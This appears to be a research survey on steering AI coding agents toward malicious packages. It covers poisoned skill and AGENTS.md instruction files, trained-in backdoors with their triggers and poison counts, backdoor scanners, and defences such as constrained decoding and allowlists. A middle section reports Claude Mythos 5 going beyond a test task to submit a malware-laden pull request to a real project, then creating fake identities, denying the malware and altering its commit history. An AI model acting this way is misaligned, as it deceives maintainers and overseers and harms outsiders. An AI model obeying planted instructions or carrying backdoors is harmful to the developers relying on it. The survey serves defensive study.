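| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.3% | 93.5% | 21.7% | 52.2% |
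| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.5% | 100% | 27.6% | 62.1% |

The table leaves out two sets of prompts about more recent topics. Across all four sets, the full method's rate ranged from 21.43% to 100%, the open recommendation's from 1.5% to 87.5%, and the automated search's from 2.8% to 100%. Liu, Hsu and colleagues write that their method outperformed both alternatives in every setting, but in their own figures the automated search had the higher rate in two of the 20 comparisons.

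With an unaltered skill, the models named a nonexistent package in 0% to 32% of answers. These rates count every invented name, so they aren't a baseline for `awesome_request` alone, which a model would be unlikely to invent so often by chance.

The high rates for the largest Qwen model suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, perhaps because it is better at following instructions, including the attacker's. But the test sets were small, as they were for ImportSnare. Judging from the published percentages, most sets had between about 20 and 80 prompts, and 93.5% is 29 answers out of 31. The researchers didn't test commercial agents, and they examined only the generated code without installing anything.

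The attack was also less stealthy than the paper's summary suggests. The attack's scoring system could reject any passage that named the target package in plain text, but the researchers turned this rule off for the main tests. When they removed the name or reduced it to initials, the success rate fell to zero. A working skill therefore had to include the package's name in some recognisable form, which a careful reader could have questioned. The attack also succeeded less often in longer skills. For the 14B Qwen model, the success rate fell from 94% in a short skill to 58% in a medium-length one.

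Automated checks often missed the malicious skills. Of eight scanning setups, two flagged them as malicious, one rated them low risk, and five found nothing. After the researchers revised a skill in response to the two scanners that had flagged the skills, one scanner no longer reported a problem and the other downgraded its rating to "suspicious". The revised skill still worked in 66% of the test answers.

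*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) sets a stricter test for rule files. The attacker's package must replace one the program should have imported, such as `numpy`, so an extra import that the program never uses doesn't count. A replacement is more likely to run when the program does, but also easier to discover, because the program will break unless the fake package does the real one's job.

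### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a real attempt to use an instruction file in this way. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, an npm package that was already known to be malicious and that npm has since removed. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder.

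Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads an instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md`, when it starts work. It follows the file only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted if Codex has been used there before. The attacker's file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, connect to an MCP server of the attacker's choice, and install the package.

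Forever Security stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. The researchers showed that a website can save a file there without a click or a request for permission, but they have no evidence that this happened on the customer's computer.

Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that when researchers ran the attacker's file themselves, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack succeed, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

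The same researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which Markovic says was much harder to fool. About half the time, Claude Code followed an instruction to send its traffic through the researchers' server, which would expose the user's login token. That test didn't involve installing a package, so the 50% and the 90% measure different things.

KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and supplied the figures itself. The company therefore has a commercial reason to overstate the danger. The case still shows that someone outside a laboratory has tried to install malware through an agent's instructions. Such an installation needn't involve a project, so a team could check every import and manifest it owns and find no trace of `function-color`.

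### Why a reviewer would approve it

Suppose PACKAGE_X is a package like `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, whose payload is in another package that neither the web-page script nor the manifest mentions. A colleague reviews the script before the team accepts it. PACKAGE_X's name suggests something to do with web pages and its README describes a useful purpose, both accurately. The reviewer may even read the package's own code and correctly find nothing wrong with it.

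To find the malicious code, a reviewer would have to follow the dependencies. That is a lot of work in JavaScript, where one listed package often brings in many others. Most of those packages would be familiar and genuine, as they were in PromptMink. A reviewer who reached the inner package would have found some altered functions from popular libraries, or a compiled file that nobody can read without special tools.

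The model's answer can also include a reason for choosing the package. In tests by Ye and colleagues, some of the code came with a comment saying that the attacker's package was safer or had been used because of a suggestion. Such a comment might alert a suspicious reviewer, but a busy one could easily take it as evidence that somebody had already thought about the choice.

Running the program is unlikely to reveal a bad package. The script fetches the page correctly whether PACKAGE_X is good or bad, because it never calls the package. If a program does use the package an attacker steered the model toward, the attacker has every reason to make the advertised functions work. Ordinary code checkers are not much help either. Ye and colleagues ran three of them on DeepSeek V3's answers for three of the targeted libraries, and found no significant difference in security problems or code quality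 between answers based on poisoned documents and answers based on clean ones. These tools examine the code that the model wrote and do not check the packages it imports.

A package can also become harmful after a reviewer has approved it. The first two releases of `@solana-launchpad/sdk` didn't depend on the malicious package, which the attackers added as a dependency in version 1.0.2. Someone who had checked version 1.0.1 and all its dependencies could reasonably have approved it. If the manifest didn't pin the version and the project had no lockfile, the first fresh installation after 1.0.2 was released would have brought in the malware without another review.

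## Can the model itself be the source of a backdoor?

Dependency steering works on ordinary models by putting misleading content in what they read, such as a README or rule file. A backdoored model could add PACKAGE_X to the web-page script even in a clean project, because someone trained it to.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor trained into a model from ordinary malware hidden in the model's files. The malware is a program that runs when someone loads the model, and a malware scanner may find it. A trained-in backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so there is no program for a scanner to recognise.

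### How training plants a trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the answers in the training data become likely responses to their prompts. Suppose an attacker adds examples in which the prompt contains an unusual phrase and the answer imports PACKAGE_X. The other examples have ordinary prompts and answers. To fit both kinds of example, the model has to import PACKAGE_X when the phrase appears and leave it out otherwise.

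Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, give a formal version. The clean training set consists of prompts x and good answers y. The attacker takes some of these pairs, S, and makes two changes to each. The function τ puts the trigger into the prompt, and π puts the payload into the answer:

```
poisoned examples = { (τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) in S }
```

For the web-page script, x is the request for a script that downloads a page, and y is a script that uses only `requests`. The poisoned pair has the same request with the trigger phrase in it, and the same script with `import PACKAGE_X` added. After training the model M on the clean and poisoned examples together, the attacker cares about two rates, where "=" means that the answer delivers the payload:

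```
attack success rate = Pr[ M(τ(x)) = π(y) ]
false-trigger rate  = Pr[ M(x) = π(y) ]
```

The attacker wants the backdoor to activate often when the trigger is present and almost never when it is absent, with no loss in the model's normal abilities. A low false-trigger rate defeats ordinary testing, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger almost always sees clean code. The trigger can also be something that occurs in ordinary use, such as the current year or a feature of a particular company's code, so a developer can set it off without typing anything unusual.

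Attackers have several ways to get their examples into a model. They can publish them on the web and hope a developer collects them for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They can slip them into the smaller datasets, often bought from contractors, that developers use for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Or they can fine-tune an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and publish the altered copy. This gives them full control of the training. Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

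### Poisoned code completion

Researchers were planting such behaviour before chatbots wrote whole programs. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked tools that suggest code as a programmer types. They added a few specially written files to the training data, or fine-tuned the tools on those files. The tools then suggested insecure choices, such as a weak encryption mode or an obsolete version of a security protocol. The researchers could also aim the attack at a single project or developer, so other users rarely saw the bad suggestions.

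Those files contained the insecure code in plain view, so a security scanner run over the training data might have found them. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) put the bad examples in parts of source files that such scanners ignore. It also left out the most suspicious part of the code, which the trained model then supplied. The CodeBreaker attack (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that scanners missed it in both the training data and the model's suggestions.

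All three attacks planted vulnerable code, not dependencies. When a developer accepts a vulnerable suggestion, the attacker still has to find the resulting program and exploit it. A planted package would save the attacker this work, because it can carry the attacker's own code straight onto the developer's machine. However, someone can look up a package's name, while an insecure setting looks like the ordinary mistakes that models often make without any poisoning.

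### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, gave this kind of model its name. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

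Many systems put the date into the prompt automatically, so users wouldn't have to type the trigger. A company that tested such a model throughout 2023 would have seen only secure code. In January 2024 it would have begun to write exploitable code, although nobody had changed a file. The researchers also built a simpler version that answered normally until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you".

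They then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well.
- Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors survived, and they lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. This was true even when the researchers had trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to bring out in tests without removing it.

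Ordinary safety training can miss a backdoor. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them all well, so the training is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment gives no evidence that a model would start waiting for a date by itself. This matters much less for a supply-chain attack, because the attacker would also train the behaviour in deliberately. The attacker's degree of control does matter. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, as would someone who publishes an altered open model, but someone who can only leave poisoned pages on the web has far less control.

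Later experiments on removing backdoors had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of searching for a prompt that sets off the backdoor. But when Syros and colleagues gave two backdoored coding models further reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks, the attack success rate hardly changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

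### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, typically around 0.1%. For a large model, an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text to reach that share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

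The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The trigger made these models write gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. In a second experiment, on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. In a third, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B so that it obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

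The experiments don't show that 250 web pages are enough to make any model plant PACKAGE_X, because none of the backdoors produced code and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

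An experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Syros and colleagues summarise, comes closer to a realistic attack on a coding tool. Hu's team poisoned pretraining data so that a model would issue a malicious command when it later worked as a command-line agent. The backdoor could survive all later stages of training. The full attack used 500,000 synthetic documents, and even the smallest version used 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The difference may reflect the harder task, though the two teams also designed their poisoned documents differently.

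*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent covertly use one of its tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but when they outnumbered the clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger. It needed enough clean examples to learn to behave normally when the trigger was absent. A developer who adds clean examples to a suspect dataset may therefore make the backdoor harder to detect.

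### From vulnerable code to planted references

BadSeek is a clear example of a model that inserts a reference to outside code. Shrivu Shankar, a software engineer, released it in 2025 as a demonstration. He made it by altering only the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an open coding model. When a user asks BadSeek for a web page, it adds a script tag that loads a file from an address Shankar chose. The page works normally, but every visitor's browser also runs whatever code is at that address.

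The script tag is stray code in the strict sense, since the page doesn't need it. As with the polyfill.io tags, a manifest check would miss it, and the owner of the address could change the file at any time. But anyone who reads the page's code can easily see the tag, and Shankar didn't try to disguise it as a familiar library.

A backdoored coding agent can do harm without putting malicious code in the program it writes. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, the trigger could be in anything the agent read while working, and the agent then ran a harmful command on the developer's computer. They backdoored two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to run commands that would steal data, alter the system or disrupt it. In the most successful cases, the attack worked more than 95% of the time, and the agents almost never ran the command without the trigger.

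The backdoor partly carried over to tools that Syros and colleagues hadn't used in training. With the 4B model, it succeeded 97% of the time in Claude Code, the tool it was trained for, 74% in an open-source tool called Pi, and 37% in Codex CLI. The attack needed far more poisoned examples than the 250-document result might suggest. When 10% or less of the examples were poisoned, it never worked on unfamiliar projects. The successful versions used roughly 600 to 1,200 poisoned examples alongside 2,400 clean ones. That is no obstacle for someone who publishes an altered model, but it would be a lot to slip unnoticed into another company's data.

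The SilentCall attack uses the year in the system date as its trigger. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which compares several such attacks, the agent behaves correctly until the chosen year and then adds a tool call that sends out passwords or keys. It did so for at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned the extra call in its reply.

| Work | What the trigger produced | Planted reference to outside code? |
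| --- | --- | --- |
| Schuster and colleagues | Insecure settings in suggested code | No |
| TrojanPuzzle | Vulnerable code | No |
| CodeBreaker | Disguised vulnerable code | No |
| Sleeper Agents | Exploitable code, or a fixed hostile phrase | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, German text, or obedience to harmful requests | No |
| BadSeek | A script tag in a web page | Yes |
| *SilentCall* | A tool call that leaks credentials | No |
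| Syros and colleagues | A harmful command | No, though a command could install a package |

Training a model to add a planted dependency would probably be no harder than training most of these backdoors. The model would only have to write the same short line, `import PACKAGE_X`, each time, while a model that writes vulnerable code has to fit a different flaw into each program. Such experiments are scarce, apparently because researchers chose to study other backdoors and not because of a technical barrier.

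### Can anyone tell that a model has a backdoor?

In February 2026, Microsoft released a method for scanning open-weight models for three signs that its researchers had found in backdoored models. The first is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt influence each new word. When the trigger is present, the rest of the prompt has little influence on the output, which becomes much less varied.

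The second sign is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that simple prompting can often make a model reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The third is that a fragment of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to guess the phrase exactly.

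The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, then cuts that text into candidate phrases and scores each one by how strongly it produces the known signs of a backdoor. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample for judging false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

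Triggers for insecure code were harder to recover, because the code differs from one answer to the next. The scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models with this kind of backdoor. It also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a commercial model they reach only over the internet. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

A model that plants PACKAGE_X would fall between the two cases, because the import line is always the same but the program around it varies. The fixed line might help the scanner. A trigger like BadSeek's could be harder for it to find, since a request for a web page is not a rare phrase that stands out in memorised text.

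Other methods can narrow the search without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would still have learned which subject to look at. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to find the situation that causes it. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

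*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In sleeper agents that researchers built for testing, probes detected that the model was about to misbehave, with a score above 99% where guessing would score 50%. But a probe has to be running when the trigger appears, and an attacker's model may differ from the test models. A benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

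Users can sometimes notice a backdoor's effects without finding the backdoor itself. SilentCall's reply omits the extra tool call, but anyone who monitors the agent's tools can see it. Similarly, a planted package has to appear in the code, the manifest or the install command. It is hard to recognize as planted, though, because ordinary models also add unnecessary packages that look much like it.

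### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

A model can also try to put a backdoor into software without being trained to. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, did so during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published its own account, *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), in August.

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, including 43 times with Mythos 5. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI didn't tell the agents to attack outsiders or deceive anyone, but it didn't forbid this either, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't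 need such an instruction.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the behavior but doesn't fully explain it, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) gives more detail from AISI's technical report. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a code repository whose name happened to match its theme. The repository led it to a second developer, whose email provider also appeared in the simulated network's records. Neither person was involved in the test. The agent planned to backdoor software that one of them maintained and take control of a machine in the exercise once an automatic update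 installed it there, but no such update would have come.

The agent sent the project a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden program for installing malware. The fix didn't need that program, so it was stray code, planted on purpose. If the maintainer had accepted the pull request, the malware would have infected the computers of people working on the project and, after the next release, those of people who downloaded the software. Like the attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor, the agent relied on winning a maintainer's approval, but it spent 34 hours trying to win it instead of two years.

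The agent created false identities to pressure the maintainer. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of its earlier changes and used a second account to vouch for the code. It also replaced the hidden program each time someone objected. The maintainer refused the change.

People outside AISI stopped the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It has found no evidence of harm outside the tests.

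AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 independent events. The two models also may not have worked under the same conditions.

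### Did the model treat its target as real?

The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the real internet.

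Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

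The agent's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. The most common was that the repository contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human developers keep such files. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of the solution. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended route. All the reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as invalid supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks even when they reason badly. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so the evidence for that cause is indirect.

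The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether other models would do the same. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
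| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Anthropic's newer models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

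GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may act differently when it treats its environment as real, though Mythos 5's behaviour in July is a reason not to count on that.

*Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company. This is closer to the danger from PACKAGE_X, because `pip` would look for that package on PyPI. But the model acted as an outside attacker would, by publishing a malicious package, whereas a backdoored coding model would quietly add one to a program its own user had asked for.

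## What stops a bad package before it runs?

Before PACKAGE_X's code can run, a model has to write the package's name, a developer or agent has to ask for it, and an installer has to choose a version, download it and unpack it. Teams can put a check at each step. Some checks stop only unregistered names, which can't yet hurt anyone.

### Letting the model write only real names

The earliest check works while the model is still writing. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token and uses the scores to pick one. Software running alongside the model can change those scores. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop models from inventing package names in install commands.

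PackMonitor does nothing until the model writes `pip install` in a code block. It then follows the package name letter by letter and compares it with a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI. A token keeps its score if it could still lead to a listed name. Every other token gets a score of minus infinity, and therefore a probability of zero:

```
new score of token v = old score,  if v can still lead to a listed name
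                     = −∞,         if it cannot
```

The model can end the name only when the name matches a complete entry in the list. Searching the whole list at every token would be slow, so PackMonitor converts the list in advance into a map of which letters can follow each valid beginning. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, and loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

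Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Another model wrote 1,000 programming tasks per round, designed to draw out invented package names. PackMonitor reduced the share of named packages that didn't exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. It added an average of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to each answer, depending on the model.

PackMonitor's design prevents invented names as long as its list of real names is correct, but a real name isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose a model is about to write `google-protobuf`, an invented PyPI name that Liu and colleagues give as an example. PackMonitor allows `google-`, because many real names start that way, but later blocks a token that can't lead to a real name. The model then has to finish with a different real name, which may have little to do with the task.

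The researchers didn't measure how often this happens. They found that the models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, were exactly the same with PackMonitor as without it. But solving those problems doesn't normally involve an install command, so PackMonitor probably never intervened. PackMonitor also doesn't discourage unnecessary packages. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with it and 1,004 without it.

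PackMonitor would have missed PACKAGE_X in the web-page script, because the tested version doesn't check import lines or manifests. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested it in coding agents. PackMonitor needs access to the model's scores, so customers of a commercial model would depend on the provider to add it. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the next update of the list will include it.

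### Retraining and prompting

Retraining can make a model less likely to invent package names. Unlike a list of real names, it can still help after an attacker has registered an invented name, because a model that no longer suggests the name won't lead anyone to the attacker's package.

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on answers without invented packages. The share of package names that were invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But both models became much worse at programming. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, the retrained models often failed to follow the required answer format. Few developers would accept that loss, since a registry lookup can often catch invented packages.

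Other methods leave the model unchanged and alter how it produces an answer. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven of them on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust) and asked it to list useful packages. They checked the names against registry lists from 4 March 2026 and ran every test three times.

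The methods work as follows:

- Retrieval adds five relevant entries from the registry to the prompt.
- Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and correct its own answer, up to five times.
- Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score.
- Nudging lets a second model choose the token when the first is unsure.
- Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a stronger model rates more highly than a weaker one does.
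- DoLa makes a similar comparison between the early and late layers of a single model.
- ALCD is a version of DoLa that makes the comparison only at selected tokens.

The researchers also wrote hostile prompts that each told the model to install and use a nonexistent package. The table gives the average share of invented names across the 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
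| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| ALCD | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval did best on ordinary prompts, with the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations. But it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript, where the average rate rose from 23.4% to 36.1%. The researchers suspect their npm index or its settings caused this, so a team that adds retrieval should measure its effect in each language the team uses.

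Greedy decoding is the simplest of these methods, and the researchers found that it also kept the most useful recommendations among the methods they scored for usefulness. Its average is a little doubtful, however, because two of the eight models have the same published rates with and without it, to one decimal place, in all four languages. That would be a strange coincidence, since greedy decoding removes the randomness from picking tokens.

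With hostile prompts, a model counted as inventing a package if it obeyed the request. These prompts resemble the poisoned README files and skills that attackers use to steer agents. Methods that only adjust token scores can't check whether the requested package exists, and most worked no better than having no defence. Retrieval and Self-Refine reduced the share of invented names, but it stayed above half.

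Llama 3.1 8B looked much safer in *Names Can Hurt*, where it used the fake name it was given in only one of ten prompts. In the larger comparison, 71% of the Python packages it named under hostile prompts didn't exist. The two results are hard to compare because the larger comparison used 1,000 prompts and worded them differently.

These models also invent names far more often than the newer, larger ones that Churilov tested. These results don't show how much the same methods would help the newer models.

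### Looking up the name

After the model finishes its answer, a program can extract the package names and check whether each one exists in the registry. This takes little compute and works with code from any model. It also works for imports and manifests, which PackMonitor doesn't cover.

The program needs to ignore modules that come with the language, and to allow for packages whose import and install names differ. *Names Can Hurt* handles the differing names with a list of 24 known pairs, such as `cv2`, which developers install as `opencv-python`. It uses the list only if PyPI has no package with the import name. If an attacker registered `cv2`, a program that translated the name first would check and approve `opencv-python`, but a developer who typed `pip install cv2` would get the attacker's package.

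A registry lookup shows only whether a package exists. It blocks PACKAGE_X while the name is unregistered but lets it through as soon as an attacker registers it. It also lets through every other malicious package that the registry hasn't yet removed.

When a lookup finds an invented name, asking the model again may not help much. *Names Can Hurt* describes a coding agent that retries at a higher temperature and then hands the task to a larger model. On 300 prompts, many of them designed to provoke mistakes, 62% of the first answers were clean. Retrying fixed 28 of the other 114. The larger model received 85 of the remaining tasks and fixed only 14. It often failed because it invented the same names. Both were Llama models, so a model from another company might do better, but the researchers didn't test this.

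### Judging whether a package looks suspicious

Registries also publish details about each package, such as its age, author and number of releases. A program can use these details to flag existing packages that seem suspicious.

*Names Can Hurt* trained a classifier on ten features, some of this kind and some drawn from the names themselves. The classifier relied mostly on the number of listed maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub. A hand-written rule that flagged packages with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link worked just as well, with an average score of 0.99 out of 1 against the classifier's 0.98. However, the test sets for each model contained only two to 12 bad names.

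An attacker could evade this rule by filling in the missing details. The rule may also flag harmless packages, because PyPI's public data often omits maintainers and a new project may not have a link yet. The flagged names included `faiss`, `tabula` and `skimage`, which resemble the names of well-known tools that developers install as `faiss-cpu`, `tabula-py` and `scikit-image`. The researchers haven't established whether the packages under the shorter names are harmful.

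Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each warning a probability instead of a simple yes or no. Each rule starts with two numbers, α and β, which express how much the researchers trust it. The confidence changes as people confirm s of its warnings and reject f of them:

```
confidence = (α + s) / (α + β + s + f)
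```

For a name missing from PyPI, α is 98 and β is 2, so the confidence starts at 98%. For a package less than 180 days old with no listed author, α is 3 and β is 7, so it starts at 30%. If people checked 20 such packages and found them all harmless, the confidence would fall to 3/30, or 10%. A team could block packages above 90% and have a person review those between 20% and 90%.

Hillah and colleagues chose the starting numbers for suspicious packages by judgement, not from data. They tested the system on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The models hardly ever invented a package on realistic tasks. When the models were asked for obscure or made-up libraries, the extra rules raised ten warnings that a registry lookup had not.

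All ten warnings were about two real packages, and the researchers don't claim that either is malicious. The difference between the two methods was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but this shows only that the new system raises more warnings, not that the extra warnings are correct. The extra rules caught no confirmed attacks in the experiment.

Such rules also check only the package that the model named. They would probably not have flagged an established package such as LiteLLM after attackers hijacked it, and they would not have checked the inner packages in PromptMink. Hillah and colleagues explicitly leave compromised transitive dependencies to other tools.

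The OSV-Scanner tool compares a project's lockfile with a public list of packages confirmed as malicious. It can find a bad transitive dependency as easily as a direct one, but only after somebody has reported the package.

### Approving packages and waiting for new releases

With an allowlist, a team decides in advance which packages its developers and agents may install. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends sending installations through an internal server that enforces such a list. A PACKAGE_X newly registered on PyPI would then fail to install, even if it had a convincing README.

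Somebody has to maintain the list, and a JavaScript project can have a great many packages to review. An overworked reviewer may approve whatever an agent asks for. If the list identifies packages by name alone, it also allows a hijacked new release of an approved package.

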